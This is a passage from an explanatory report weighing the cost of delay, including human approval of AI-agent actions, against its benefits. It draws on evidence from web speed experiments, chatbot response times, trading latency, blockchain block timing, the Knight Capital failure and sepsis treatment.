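If the $200 quotation followed the Fiverr figures, the break-even delay would fall from 22 minutes to five or six, because the review in the example can make up for a loss of at most 22% of the quotation's value. But slow approval would be easier to justify, because delay after the first few minutes costs comparatively little. With a 60-minute half-life, a six-hour review is worthwhile only if a wrong quotation costs more than about $8,200. On the Fiverr figures, a same-day review is worthwhile if a wrong quotation costs more than about $4,800.

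### Slowing a website on purpose

A website operator can make randomly chosen customers wait, which a sales manager would hesitate to do. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, describe the general method from their experience at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies. The operator splits users at random between two versions of a site, keeps each user on the same version for every visit and compares what the groups do. Their experiments had at least hundreds of thousands of users and usually millions, which is enough to detect very small effects.

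A slowdown experiment compares two versions of a site that are identical except that one adds a fixed delay. Adding a delay takes very little engineering, whereas making a site faster can take months. If sales change roughly linearly with small changes in speed, the loss in sales from an extra tenth of a second also estimates the gain from saving one. A talk published by VWO describes another use at the search engine Bing. If a new feature makes pages 50 milliseconds slower, engineers can use the estimate to work out how well the feature would do if it ran more efficiently.

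A summary of the paper by Kohavi and his co-authors, *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* (2017), repeats a figure that Greg Linden made public, that slowing Amazon by 100 milliseconds reduced sales by 1%. The blog post *Speed matters* reports that when Google's researchers added 100 to 400 milliseconds to searches, users made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches a day. The loss grew the longer users had the slow version, and it persisted after the delay ended. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) estimates that each tenth of a second saved was worth $18 million a year to Bing in 2017.

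These effects are small in percentage terms. Kohavi and colleagues report that most experiments at Bing fail, and that the successful ones usually improve the main measures by 0.1% to 1%. They recommend applying Twyman's law, which says that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. They calculate that if only one idea in 500 is a real breakthrough, a result that just passes the usual statistical test has about a 3% chance of being one. By that standard, a hundredfold effect from a 25-minute delay needs a lot of checking.

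Random assignment isolates the effect of delay only if nothing else differs between the groups. Kohavi and colleagues report that Bing blocked rogue advertising software for some users, which made pages hundreds of milliseconds faster and raised revenue by several million dollars a year. But those users also saw a cleaner page, so the faster loading may have contributed little to the increase.

A large experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba has the same limitation. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen customer-service staff an AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. Those staff finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but their customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days. The assistant also changed what the staff wrote and how much the customers had to do, so a firm can't infer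 from the higher ratings what customers would pay for speed. Among the fifth of staff with the best prior ratings, using the assistant lowered ratings and led more customers to come back.

### Congestion as a natural experiment

The effect of slow chatbot answers is hard to measure because an answer may take longer when the question is harder or the reply is longer. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used congestion at the companies that run the models to separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the content. Their main data come from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models, compare the answers, and may vote for one or ask a follow-up question.

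They first estimated how long each answer should have taken, given its model, month and length and the amount of reasoning that preceded it. An answer's slowness is then

slowness = ln(actual time) − ln(expected time),

so a value of 0.7 means that the answer took about twice as long as usual. For each answer they also calculated how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day. One visitor can't cause a busy day at the provider, so if people ask fewer follow-up questions on slow days, the wait is the likeliest reason. They compared models within the same day, which removes anything that affected all of them at once.

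The sample contained 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026, and the typical visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers. Of the visitors, 23.1% asked a second question. Each unit of slowness reduced this share by 1.8 percentage points, or about 1.3 points for each doubling of the wait (1.8 × ln 2). That estimate uses all the variation in slowness. Using only the part due to congestion, Chen and colleagues estimated a reduction of 2.0 points per unit, with a standard error of 1.0, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly 4 points. This second estimate is imprecise because an ordinary swing in congestion lengthened answer times by only about 10%.

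Most of the loss came from long waits. Visitors whose median wait was anywhere from 10 to 40 seconds asked follow-up questions at almost the same rate. The rate was 0.9 points lower around 55 seconds and 3.6 points lower around 111 seconds. If this holds elsewhere, a firm that cuts a wait from 40 seconds to 20 gains hardly anything, while one that cuts it from two minutes to one gains quite a lot. (This breakdown uses all the variation, not just the congestion.)

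Response time had no detectable effect on votes. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points. A vote compares two answers, so if both are slow, neither is at a disadvantage, although the visitor may still give up. A firm that measures only customers' satisfaction with the replies they receive could likewise miss the customers who give up.

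Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,378,514 replies from WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, where the median wait was 6 seconds. Comparing models that people used in the same clock hour, they found that each unit of slowness from congestion made users 1.8 percentage points less likely to send another message, from an average of 39.2%. The effect was clear for older GPT-3.5 models, but for GPT-4-class models the estimate was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, rather than among the slowest replies as in the earlier analysis.

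The design assumes that congestion affects people only through the wait. But a blocked server can also make the website sluggish, and the models on compar:IA wrote slightly less reasoning on busy days, which might have made their answers worse. Some users also stop because the first answer told them what they needed, so a follow-up question isn't always a good sign.

### Days of delivery, minutes on hold

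When an American clothing retailer opened a new distribution centre, customers in the western states began to receive their online orders sooner, without any announcement. Fisher, Gallino and Xu (2019) used this to measure the value of speed, in a study that the American Marketing Association's *Is faster delivery worth it for your firm's bottom line* summarises. They compared the change in western sales with the change elsewhere:

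effect = change in the west − change elsewhere.

If, to use invented figures, western sales rose by 8% and sales elsewhere by 3%, the estimated effect of faster delivery would be 5 percentage points. The subtraction removes national trends, such as a good season for coats, but not a boom in the west that happened to start at the same time as the faster delivery.

They found that online sales rose by 1.45% for each business day saved, starting from a delivery time of seven days. The gain grew gradually as customers learned from their own orders that delivery had become faster, and sales in the retailer's physical shops rose too. A comparison of only the first orders after the change would have missed much of this. Slow approvals could also do damage that is hard to see at first, if a customer accepts a late quotation but asks another supplier next time.

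Telephone queues show patience more directly, because callers either stay or hang up. Chen and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that longer waits lead people to leave. Akşin and co-authors (2013) studied callers to a call centre, and Batt and Terwiesch (2015) studied patients in an emergency department.

Such records don't show how much longer the callers who got through would have waited, so the average wait of those who hung up underestimates callers' patience. Suppose that each minute 10% of the remaining callers hang up and staff answer 40%, both at a constant rate. Of every 100 callers, 20 hang up and 80 get through, and both groups wait two minutes on average. Together they spend 200 minutes on hold, which is one hang-up for every ten minutes of waiting, so the average caller would wait ten minutes if nobody answered. The quotation firm should calculate its rate of loss the same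 way, by dividing the number of customers lost by the total time that all customers spent waiting.

### Why seconds don't convert into hours

The studies cover delays from a tenth of a second to several days:

| Setting | Delay | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's website | 0.1 seconds | 1% fewer sales |
| Google searches | 0.1–0.4 seconds | 0.2–0.6% fewer searches a day |
| compar:IA chatbots | Doubling of a wait, typically 26 seconds | 1.3 points fewer follow-up questions, from 23.1% |
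| Fiverr freelancers | 31–60 minutes | 46% lower odds of a purchase |
| Clothing retailer | One business day | About 1.5% fewer online sales |

The result for web page delays can't be scaled up to estimate the loss from slow replies. If each tenth of a second removed 1% of Amazon's remaining sales, a one-minute delay would leave 0.24% of them, yet freelancers on Fiverr who took more than half an hour to reply kept over half of their odds. Scaling the Fiverr result down to web page delays fails too. Spread evenly, the Fiverr loss comes to about 0.002% per tenth of a second, hundreds of times less than the Amazon figure.

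People wait differently in these settings. Someone who has clicked a link is looking at the screen with nothing else to do, and can switch to another site with one click. Someone who has asked a freelancer for a price goes back to work and checks for messages later. A shopper who orders a coat has already paid and expects to wait several days. Waiting an extra hour for a quotation to be approved is most like waiting for the freelancer's price. The web experiments are relevant mainly to automated checks that run while a customer watches the screen.

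### When a slower answer does better

Customers sometimes prefer the slower of two services, usually because they can see work going on. Buell and Norton (2011) called this the labour illusion. According to Chen and colleagues, Buell and Norton's participants used simulated travel and dating websites that either returned results at once or displayed the search in progress while the user waited. Users valued the service more when they watched the search, even though the results were identical. The wait helped only by allowing time for the display. When the experimenters varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, users tended to value the service less the longer they waited, with or without the display.

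Chen and colleagues found something similar in real use. From March 2026, compar:IA stored answers to common questions and randomly chose whether the next visitor with the same question got a stored answer or watched a model write a new one. Stored answers typically appeared in 0.3 seconds and new ones in 4.3. When visitors picked a winner, an instant answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to be chosen. For 265 texts that visitors had judged in both forms, the same text won 57% of these votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect.

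This doesn't justify adding delay, because answers that took longer to write won no more votes. The experiment can't show whether readers credited the visible effort or simply found gradual text easier to follow. But in a laboratory study by Tan and co-authors (2026), which Chen and colleagues also discuss, people who waited 9 seconds for a chatbot to start its answer rated the answer as more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds did. Waiting 20 seconds brought no further gain.

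People tolerate less delay in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to AI characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Delays above 4 seconds made the experience worse. A thinking gesture and a "let's see" made the wait feel shorter, but a loading icon with a sound didn't help significantly. The paper also cites studies of text chatbots in which users preferred a short delay to none because it seemed more realistic.

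A very quick reply from a human can even backfire. Chen and colleagues also describe a study by Zhang and Narayandas (2026) of customers whom a chatbot had just failed to understand. When a human agent with AI help then answered unusually fast, those customers assumed they were still talking to the chatbot, and their mood worsened.

These benefits all come from delays of a minute or less, while the customer is watching. A customer whose quotation waits an hour for approval sees nothing during that time. The nearest evidence on longer waits is an experiment on wording by Hart and her co-authors. George Mason University reports that a late message promising to stay in close contact won more work than a prompt message in neutral language. A prompt message with the same promise won even more.

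## How much does delay cost in trading?

Delay is easier to measure in trading than in sales, because a trader who waits an hour to buy a share can look up how far the price moved, while a firm can only estimate how many customers it lost by quoting slowly. The best-known studies of speed in trading concern delays of microseconds (millionths of a second), which are too short for anyone to approve anything. An approval takes minutes or days, and the cost of that delay depends mostly on what the trader knows that other traders don't.

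### What a waiting order costs

Suppose an AI agent proposes buying 10,000 shares priced at $50.00 each. A manager approves the order an hour later, when the price is $50.20. The firm's own buying then pushes the price up, so the firm pays an average of $50.30 for 8,000 shares and gives up on the other 2,000. The shares close at $50.80.

If the firm had bought all the shares at ten o'clock for $50.00, it would have been $8,000 ahead by the close. It is actually $4,000 ahead. The difference is the implementation shortfall, a measure that Moallemi and Sağlam (2013), in *The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading*, take from a 1988 paper by Perold. It has three parts:

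| Part of the shortfall | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8,000 × $0.20 | $1,600 |
| Price impact | 8,000 × $0.10 | $800 |
| Trades never made | 2,000 × $0.80 | $1,600 |

The division is partly a matter of convention. The 20-cent price rise also applied to the 2,000 shares that the firm never bought. Counting this as a delay cost raises the delay total to $2,000 and lowers the last row to $1,200. If the firm gave up because the price had risen too far, a faster approval might have saved that money too. The price-impact row also includes any rise that would have happened even if the firm had not been buying.

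The price could just as well have fallen to $49.90, in which case the hour's delay would have saved the firm $800 on the same 8,000 shares. Over many orders, such gains and losses cancel out unless prices tend to move in the direction of the firm's trades. In Moallemi and Sağlam's model, a seller who has no special information and doesn't mind risk is indifferent between selling at the current best bid and selling at a later one, because delay makes her sale price less certain but doesn't lower it on average.

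Waiting an hour for approval costs money on average if the agent knows something that other traders are about to learn. This cost can be hard to detect in a firm's records. If the price typically moves 25 cents in an hour and delay costs an average of 1 cent a share, the firm needs about 2,500 independent orders to distinguish that cost from random price movements.

### How fast an advantage fades

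Alpha is the return that a stock earns beyond what its risk and the general market would explain. *Alpha Decay* (Di Mascio, Lines and Naik, 2017) found that stocks newly bought by professional asset managers kept earning alpha for twelve months, in shrinking amounts. The managers held their stocks for 2.2 years on average, much longer than the alpha lasted.

At that pace, a day's delay costs little. Suppose a purchase earns 3% of alpha over a year of 250 trading days, with the daily amount declining linearly to zero. The first day contributes about 0.024%, so on a $1 million purchase, an approval that takes a day costs $240 and one that takes an hour costs about $37. A day's review is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would cost more, on average, than the $240 plus the reviewer's time.

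The decay is slow partly because of how the managers trade. Di Mascio, Lines and Naik (2015) report in an earlier draft that managers kept buying a stock in small amounts for as long as its alpha lasted, and bought more when more of the mispricing remained. If they had bought everything at once, the price would probably have adjusted sooner. The twelve months are therefore a poor guide to how long a signal would last if many traders rushed to use it.

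Competition makes managers trade faster. According to the draft, managers traded more aggressively when more of them were after the same information, and their stocks then earned less alpha, though only in the first three to six months. The 2017 version also reports that managers traded faster when their information was more alike.

This could matter for AI agents because firms using similar language models to read the same company announcement may reach similar conclusions at almost the same moment. If the 3% advantage had a half-life of one hour instead of fading over a year, waiting an hour for approval would cost $15,000 on the $1 million purchase instead of $37.

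A firm can find out which case it is in without risking money by recording the price when the agent makes each proposal and again at set times afterwards. It should include proposals that the reviewer refuses and keep separate records for each kind of signal.

### Trading slowly on purpose

Large investors deliberately delay much of their trading. Moallemi and Sağlam describe how a pension fund splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and spreads them over the day. This reduces price impact because the fund never demands too many shares at once.

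Suppose buying 10,000 shares at once pushes the average price up by 20 cents. If the firm splits the order into n equal lots an hour apart, and the price recovers between lots, the impact falls to 20/n cents a share. Meanwhile the price rises by 2 cents an hour as other traders learn what the firm knows. The average share waits (n − 1)/2 hours, so the total cost in cents per share is

20/n + (n − 1).

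Buying all the shares at once costs 20 cents a share, splitting the purchase into four or five lots costs 8 cents a share, and splitting it into ten costs 11 cents. In this example, the firm should spread the purchase over three or four hours, even though it could finish in seconds.

If the whole order waits an hour for a manager's approval, each share costs 2 cents more and the price impact is just as large. But gradual trading leaves time for a review. The agent could buy the first of four lots immediately while the manager checks the proposal, and she could stop a mistaken order after only a quarter of it has been bought. The review would then cause no delay, and this arrangement works as long as the firm can resell the first lot without much loss.

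### The cost of half a second

Moallemi and Sağlam also calculated the cost of delays too short for human approval, such as those from networks and slow software. In their model, a seller has a few seconds to sell one share. She can use a market order, which sells immediately at the bid, the highest price that buyers are offering, or she can set a minimum price with a limit order and wait for a buyer. Impatient buyers arrive at random and will pay up to δ above the bid, where δ is the spread between the bid and the lowest price that sellers are asking.

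If her orders took effect instantly, she would keep her limit price exactly δ above the bid by changing it whenever the bid moved. With a delay of Δt, the bid moves before her new price reaches the exchange. She has to ask for less than δ, because at the full δ there is about an even chance that the bid has fallen and her price is too high for the next buyer.

How much less depends on how far the bid typically moves during the delay. For a random walk with volatility σ, this is σ√Δt. As a share of what she would gain by reacting instantly, the delay costs approximately

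(σ√Δt / δ) × √ln(δ² / (2πσ²Δt)).

The first factor compares the typical price move with the spread. The second is the number of typical moves she should subtract as a safety margin.

Goldman Sachs shares had an average spread of 5.8 cents and daily volatility of $1.92 on 4 January 2010. With these figures, the formula gives a cost of 21% for a half-second delay and 4% for a five-millisecond delay, while Moallemi and Sağlam report about 20% and 5%. Doubling the volatility would raise the cost of the five-millisecond delay to 7%. Cutting the delay from five milliseconds to zero saves more than cutting it from 500 milliseconds to 400, which is one reason fast traders keep paying to get faster.

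Reacting at human speed became more costly for most stocks on the New York Stock Exchange between 1995 and 2005. Moallemi and Sağlam estimate that the median cost of a half-second delay, which they take as the reaction time of a very fast human trader, rose from about 5% to 14% over that period. Spreads had narrowed, partly because the exchange allowed smaller price steps, so the same price movement took a larger share of the seller's gain.

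Delay costs most people very little money. Cutting it from half a second to under a millisecond saves 0.15 to 0.25 cents per share when the spread is one cent. That is comparable to the exchange fees large investors pay, and far less than the 10 cents a share that a small investor might pay a broker.

The formula holds only for very short delays, so it can't estimate the cost of waiting for a human approval. For the Goldman Sachs shares, the estimated cost peaks at a delay of about 1.3 seconds and then falls, and beyond 3.4 seconds the formula requires the square root of a negative number. The model still gives an upper limit on the cost. The seller can sell at the bid however late her orders arrive, so on average she loses at most the 5.8-cent spread, or 0.034% of the $170 share price. That limit applies only to a seller with no special information.

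### Races for old prices

Moallemi and Sağlam leave out competition between fast traders. *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies* (Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues, 2020) simulated thousands of trading days in which some traders tried to profit from an imbalance between buy and sell orders. Traders farther from the exchange made less money, but their rank in speed mattered more than the length of the delay. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) finds that such an imbalance is less useful to a trader who can't replace her orders each time it changes.

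A trader's speed relative to others matters because many opportunities go to whoever acts first. When the price of a US stock-index contract jumps in Chicago, related assets elsewhere are briefly still on offer at their old prices. Buyers rush to accept those offers while sellers rush to withdraw them.

Ordinary market data omit failed orders, so they can identify who won such a race but not who lost. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) therefore used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data covered the FTSE 350 index of large British companies on 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. They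 valued each race by comparing its price with the market price shortly afterwards.

Each of the hundred largest companies' stocks averaged 537 races a day, and these races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth about £2, and about one in five lost money when measured a second later. Six firms won 82% of the races.

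Race profits were about 0.0053% of the volume traded outside races. Investors paid an average spread of just over 0.03%, so eliminating the races could lower that cost by about 17%. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that £60 million a year is at stake in Britain and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is much less certain, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

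A human approval that takes half a second lasts at least 50,000 times as long as the usual winning margin, so an agent that needs one can't win these races. It can still lose money if it leaves an old price on the market. Traders outside the six leading firms did only 20% of the buying and selling at old prices, but they had posted 58% of the offers in those trades. A firm can limit this loss by letting its agent cancel orders without approval, even if it requires approval for new ones.

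### If everyone waits

The winner of a race takes the £2 from the trader whose price was out of date. Society mainly loses what firms spend on faster cables, microwave links and engineers to win these races, and any trading that wider spreads discourage.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose replacing continuous trading with auctions at fixed intervals, such as every second. Being ten microseconds faster would then rarely matter, and traders would have to compete on price. By this argument, society would lose very little from the slightly longer wait. Moallemi, in an article from Columbia Business School, also doubts that trading in microseconds helps entrepreneurs raise capital.

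Hasbrouck and Saar (2013), in *Low-Latency Trading*, conclude that more high-speed activity narrows spreads, increases the number of shares on offer and reduces short-term volatility. This is consistent with the findings on races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill object to the races but agree that the move to electronic trading has made markets cheaper to use overall. Because Budish helped devise the auctions that would end the races, it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the measurement elsewhere.

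The argument is stronger for a rule that delays all competitors equally, because a firm that waits an hour for approval while its rivals trade still bears its full loss.

A delay that is the same for every trader can still harm one side of the market, as happens with automated market makers. An automated market maker is a blockchain program that trades from a pool of two assets and calculates its price from the amounts in the pool. Investors supply the assets and earn a fee on each trade. The blockchain carries out trades in batches called blocks, and the pool's price doesn't change between them. If the price on other exchanges moves by more than the fee, arbitrageurs trade with the pool at the old price in the next block, and the investors lose what the arbitrageurs gain.

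Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, calculate the share of blocks in which this happens as

P = 1 / (1 + (γ/σ)√(2/Δt)),

where γ is the fee, σ is the daily volatility and Δt is the average time between blocks, in days. For a common type of pool, the arbitrageurs' daily profit per dollar in the pool is very close to P × σ²/8. With a fee of 0.3% and a volatility of 5% a day, the formula gives:

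| Average time between blocks | Blocks with a profitable arbitrage | Investors' daily loss on $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.9% | $3 |
| 12 seconds | 12% | $38 |
| 2 minutes | 30% | $95 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | $155 |
| 1 hour | 71% | $221 |

Without a fee, the loss would be about $312 a day at all these intervals, because arbitrageurs make fewer but larger profits when blocks are less frequent. The fee protects investors when blocks are frequent, since the price rarely moves by 0.3% in a fraction of a second.

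For short intervals, the loss grows with the square root of the time between blocks, so quadrupling that time doubles the loss. The loss also grows with the cube of volatility. With 12-second blocks, doubling volatility to 10% raises the daily loss roughly sevenfold, from $38 to about $272. These results come from a model in which arbitrageurs pay no transaction charges other than the pool's fee.

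Longer gaps between trades protect people who post prices in Budish and colleagues' auctions, because they can revise their prices before the next auction. The same gaps harm people who invest in these pools, because the pool's price is fixed until the next block. Like a trader in the auctions, an AI agent can revise a draft quotation, but a quotation the firm has already sent stays open at the old price until somebody withdraws it.

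### When being late pays

On Ethereum, a blockchain that allots 12 seconds to each block, one participant at a time has the right to propose the next block. Specialist firms assemble blocks and bid for the proposer to choose theirs. *Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) found that proposers can earn more by waiting, because the bids rise as new transactions arrive. Using more than 150 million bids from March and April 2023, it estimated that each second of waiting was worth 0.0065 ether, Ethereum's currency.

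The gain doesn't last. Other participants vote on the block no later than four seconds into its turn, and a block without enough support can drop out of the chain. Blocks that proposers signed within two seconds kept almost all of their votes, but support fell steeply after that. Suppose a block is worth 0.1 ether after two seconds. Waiting another second adds 0.0065 ether, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than about six percentage points to the risk of losing the whole block. (This differs from the option value of waiting, because the proposer learns nothing that would make her cancel.)

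In 2023, proposers typically signed about 0.77 seconds after their turn began, but the delay was mostly not an attempt to earn more. The signing process itself took up about three-quarters of the time between a bid becoming available and the proposer signing it. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues suggest that large operators such as Coinbase and Kraken may use elaborate remote systems to sign securely. If so, a security control slightly raised the value of the action it delayed. At the researchers' estimated rate, the typical signing time of 0.42 seconds added about 0.003 ether to that value.

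Proposers can't all gain by delaying, because in the model a proposer's extra income depends on the time since the previous block. If every proposer is one second late, blocks are still 12 seconds apart and nobody earns more.

The gain also depends on having no competitor. *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) finds that when two proposers compete for the same block, neither has a reason to delay if they are equally fast, and the faster one has a reason to only if its rival is extremely slow. The quotation firm is in a similar position because its customers ask several suppliers at once, so it can't expect to profit by making customers wait.

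### Why limits on orders are automatic

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the American brokerage firm Knight Capital caused heavy losses. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the firm's automated order router sent millions of orders while processing 212 small orders from retail customers. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares.

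CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that a known coding defect prevented the router from detecting when it had filled an order. Knight was left with several billion dollars of unwanted holdings, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Finance Magnates (2013) puts the loss at $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router was out of control. The penalty announced by the SEC (2013) was much smaller, at $12 million.

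Human approval of each order wouldn't have been a practical safeguard. At one order per second, checking four million orders would take a person 46 days without a break. A manager who approved only the 212 customer orders would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in how the router executed them. A program that compared the number of shares traded with the number ordered could have stopped the router almost immediately.

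American rules already required automated protection of this kind. A legal note on Mondaq explains that brokers with direct access to a market must have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that firms need controls that halt a malfunctioning system. It quotes an SEC official who cited the speed of trading as a reason to hold brokers to high standards. Exchanges also run their own checks. Aquilina and colleagues describe computers at the edge of the London exchange that check every incoming message for risk before it can lead to a trade.

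Such a check costs most traders almost nothing. By Moallemi and Sağlam's formula, an extra ten microseconds would have cost the seller of Goldman Sachs shares about 0.014 cents a share. But that delay could decide a race, so a racing firm has a reason to skimp on checks if its rivals do. Requiring similar checks of every firm reduces that incentive, because it leaves their ranking in speed largely unchanged.

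People still have to set the limits, test the software and decide which orders need individual approval, but they can do most of this work before trading starts. The SEC found that Knight had not adequately reviewed whether its controls worked. Such a review could take days without delaying any customer's order.

An order can be a poor investment without breaking any automatic limit. If an agent's signals fade over months, a firm has time for a person to review its large orders as well. If they fade within an hour, the firm has to rely mainly on limits set in advance, and it should keep each order small enough that it can afford a mistake.

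## What do emergency, security and payment operations show?

Hospitals record when patients got antibiotics and whether they survived, and police forces log when a call came in, when an officer arrived and whether the case ended in a charge. These records link delay to outcomes, but simply comparing fast and slow cases can mislead because staff chose whom to help first, usually by how urgent each case looked. In all the examples below, people rather than AI agents made the decisions, and most of the delays had causes other than approval.

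### Sepsis treatment, hour by hour

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2013 New York State began requiring hospitals to follow protocols for recognising and treating it quickly. *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) used the records that hospitals then had to submit. It measured how long staff took to complete three steps: taking a blood culture, measuring lactate (a marker of how ill the patient is) and giving broad-spectrum antibiotics. The clock started when staff began the protocol, so it covers the time between deciding to treat a patient and treating them, which is fairly close to control delay.

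The main analysis covered 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals. Half received all three steps within 1.3 hours. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity, each extra hour taken to complete the steps raised the odds of dying in hospital by 4% (95% confidence interval 2% to 5%).

About 22.8% of the patients died, or odds of 0.295. Multiplying those odds by 1.04 gives 0.307, or a 23.5% chance of death. An hour's delay is therefore associated with a death rate about 0.7 percentage points higher, or about one more death for every 140 patients who wait the extra hour. The confidence interval runs from roughly one in 285 to one in 115.

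The chance of survival drops from 77.2% to 76.5% in an hour, a slightly smaller relative decline than the quotation's loss of value in a minute. But if the delay causes the deaths, a hospital that treated 1,000 such patients an hour sooner would save about seven lives.

Delays in giving intravenous fluid seemed to matter much less. The protocol called for a large dose for patients with very low blood pressure or high lactate. Each extra hour before staff finished giving it raised the odds of death by only 1%, and the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. On this evidence, a hospital that could speed up only one of the two treatments would do better to speed up the antibiotics.

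### When the worst cases go first

Of the patients who had all three steps within three hours, 22.6% died, compared with 23.6% of those who waited longer. The odds of death were about 6% higher for those who waited longer, and 14% higher after Seymour and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients.

It grew partly because the patients whom staff treated fastest were sicker in some ways. They had higher lactate, were slightly older, and more often had bacteria in their blood cultures. When the worst cases get the fastest response, this severity bias makes speed look less useful than it is, and can even make it look harmful.

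Suppose a hospital sees 100 severe and 100 mild cases. Prompt treatment cuts the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Staff treat 90 severe and 10 mild cases promptly and the rest late. On average, 36.5 of the 100 patients treated promptly die, compared with 14 of the 100 treated late. Prompt treatment lowers every patient's risk, but the totals make it look harmful because most of the patients treated promptly were severe cases.

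Adjustment can remove only the differences that staff recorded. If a doctor hurries because a patient looks grey and confused but does not record this, the true effect of delay may be larger than 4% an hour. It may also be smaller, because an overcrowded department may give antibiotics late and also provide worse care in other ways, which could cause some of the deaths. The patients who waited longer also had more end-stage kidney disease (12.7% against 10.1%), so they weren't healthier in every respect.

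A sales team that calls its best leads first has the opposite problem, because its records will overstate how much speed increases sales. A firm that studies its own approval delays could make either mistake. If reviewers approve repairs for the worst faults fastest, the firm's records will show the most damage after the shortest delays. The firm would learn more from delays unrelated to the proposal, such as those that occur because the reviewer is at lunch when it arrives.

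### A trial that found no benefit

Randomisation removes severity bias, because chance decides who gets the faster treatment. The Dutch PHANTASi trial, published in 2018, randomly assigned 2,672 people with suspected sepsis to receive antibiotics either in the ambulance or after they reached the hospital. *Towards Understanding the Effective Use of Antibiotics for Sepsis*, which reuses the trial's database, reports that the ambulance group got antibiotics a median of 96 minutes earlier. *Randomised feasibility study of prehospital recognition and antibiotics for emergency patients*, which compares its own much smaller trial with PHANTASi, reports that the earlier treatment in PHANTASi didn't improve survival.

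This result is compatible with the New York study, although the two seem to conflict. Only about 8% of the Dutch patients died within 28 days. If each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%, a 96-minute delay would raise an 8% risk to just under 8.5%. A trial of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so it had little chance of detecting a difference of half a point. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting it.

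PHANTASi is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from treating patients like these 96 minutes earlier, but it isn't evidence that delay is harmless.

The patients also differed. PHANTASi took people with sepsis of any severity, and many were only mildly ill. Patients who waited for antibiotics still received other treatment. *An overview of positive cultures and clinical outcomes in septic patients*, another analysis of the trial, describes usual care in the ambulance as fluids and oxygen, which may have protected some of them.

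The value of giving antibiotics quickly probably depends on how ill the patient is. The review *Prehospital Administration of Antibiotics for Patients with Suspected Severe Infection* (2026) says that earlier studies did not consistently find fewer deaths with faster antibiotics in patients without shock (dangerously low blood pressure). But it cites data from three Dutch hospitals in which faster antibiotics made no difference at any severity. *Prehospital administration of broad‐spectrum antibiotics for sepsis patients* (2022), however, cites a study of almost 18,000 patients in which mortality rose with every hour of delay. The evidence for hurrying is stronger for patients in shock than for others, and none of it applies to emergencies such as cardiac arrest, where blood stops circulating and minutes matter.

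### What checking first can prevent

Giving antibiotics faster leaves less time to find out whether the patient needs them. In 2016 an international guideline recommended giving adults antibiotics within an hour of recognising sepsis. According to *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, a task force of the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support the guideline because an hour might be too short to investigate the illness properly and some patients would get antibiotics unnecessarily. Unnecessary antibiotics also encourage resistant bacteria, which harms people other than the patient.

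The same paper describes an analysis of children with sepsis in New York. Those who had a blood culture, antibiotics and fluid all within an hour had 41% lower odds of dying. Antibiotics alone within an hour were associated with 22% lower odds, but that result was statistically compatible with no effect. The two confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the comparison can't establish that the full set of steps works better than prompt antibiotics alone. Better organisation at hospitals that complete all three steps within an hour could also explain the lower odds. *Completion of the 1-Hour Sepsis Bundle on 90-Day Mortality in Adult Patients* (2025) notes that other studies of one-hour treatment found no improvement in mortality.

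Some checks take so little time that they are worthwhile even in an emergency. In the small ambulance trial whose paper discussed PHANTASi, four patients entered the study before anyone discovered they were allergic to antibiotics. If an allergy check takes one minute, the delay would cause about one extra death per 8,600 patients at the rate Seymour and colleagues estimated. The check is worth making if it prevents more deaths than that, even without counting the reactions patients survive.

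### When an insurer has to approve first

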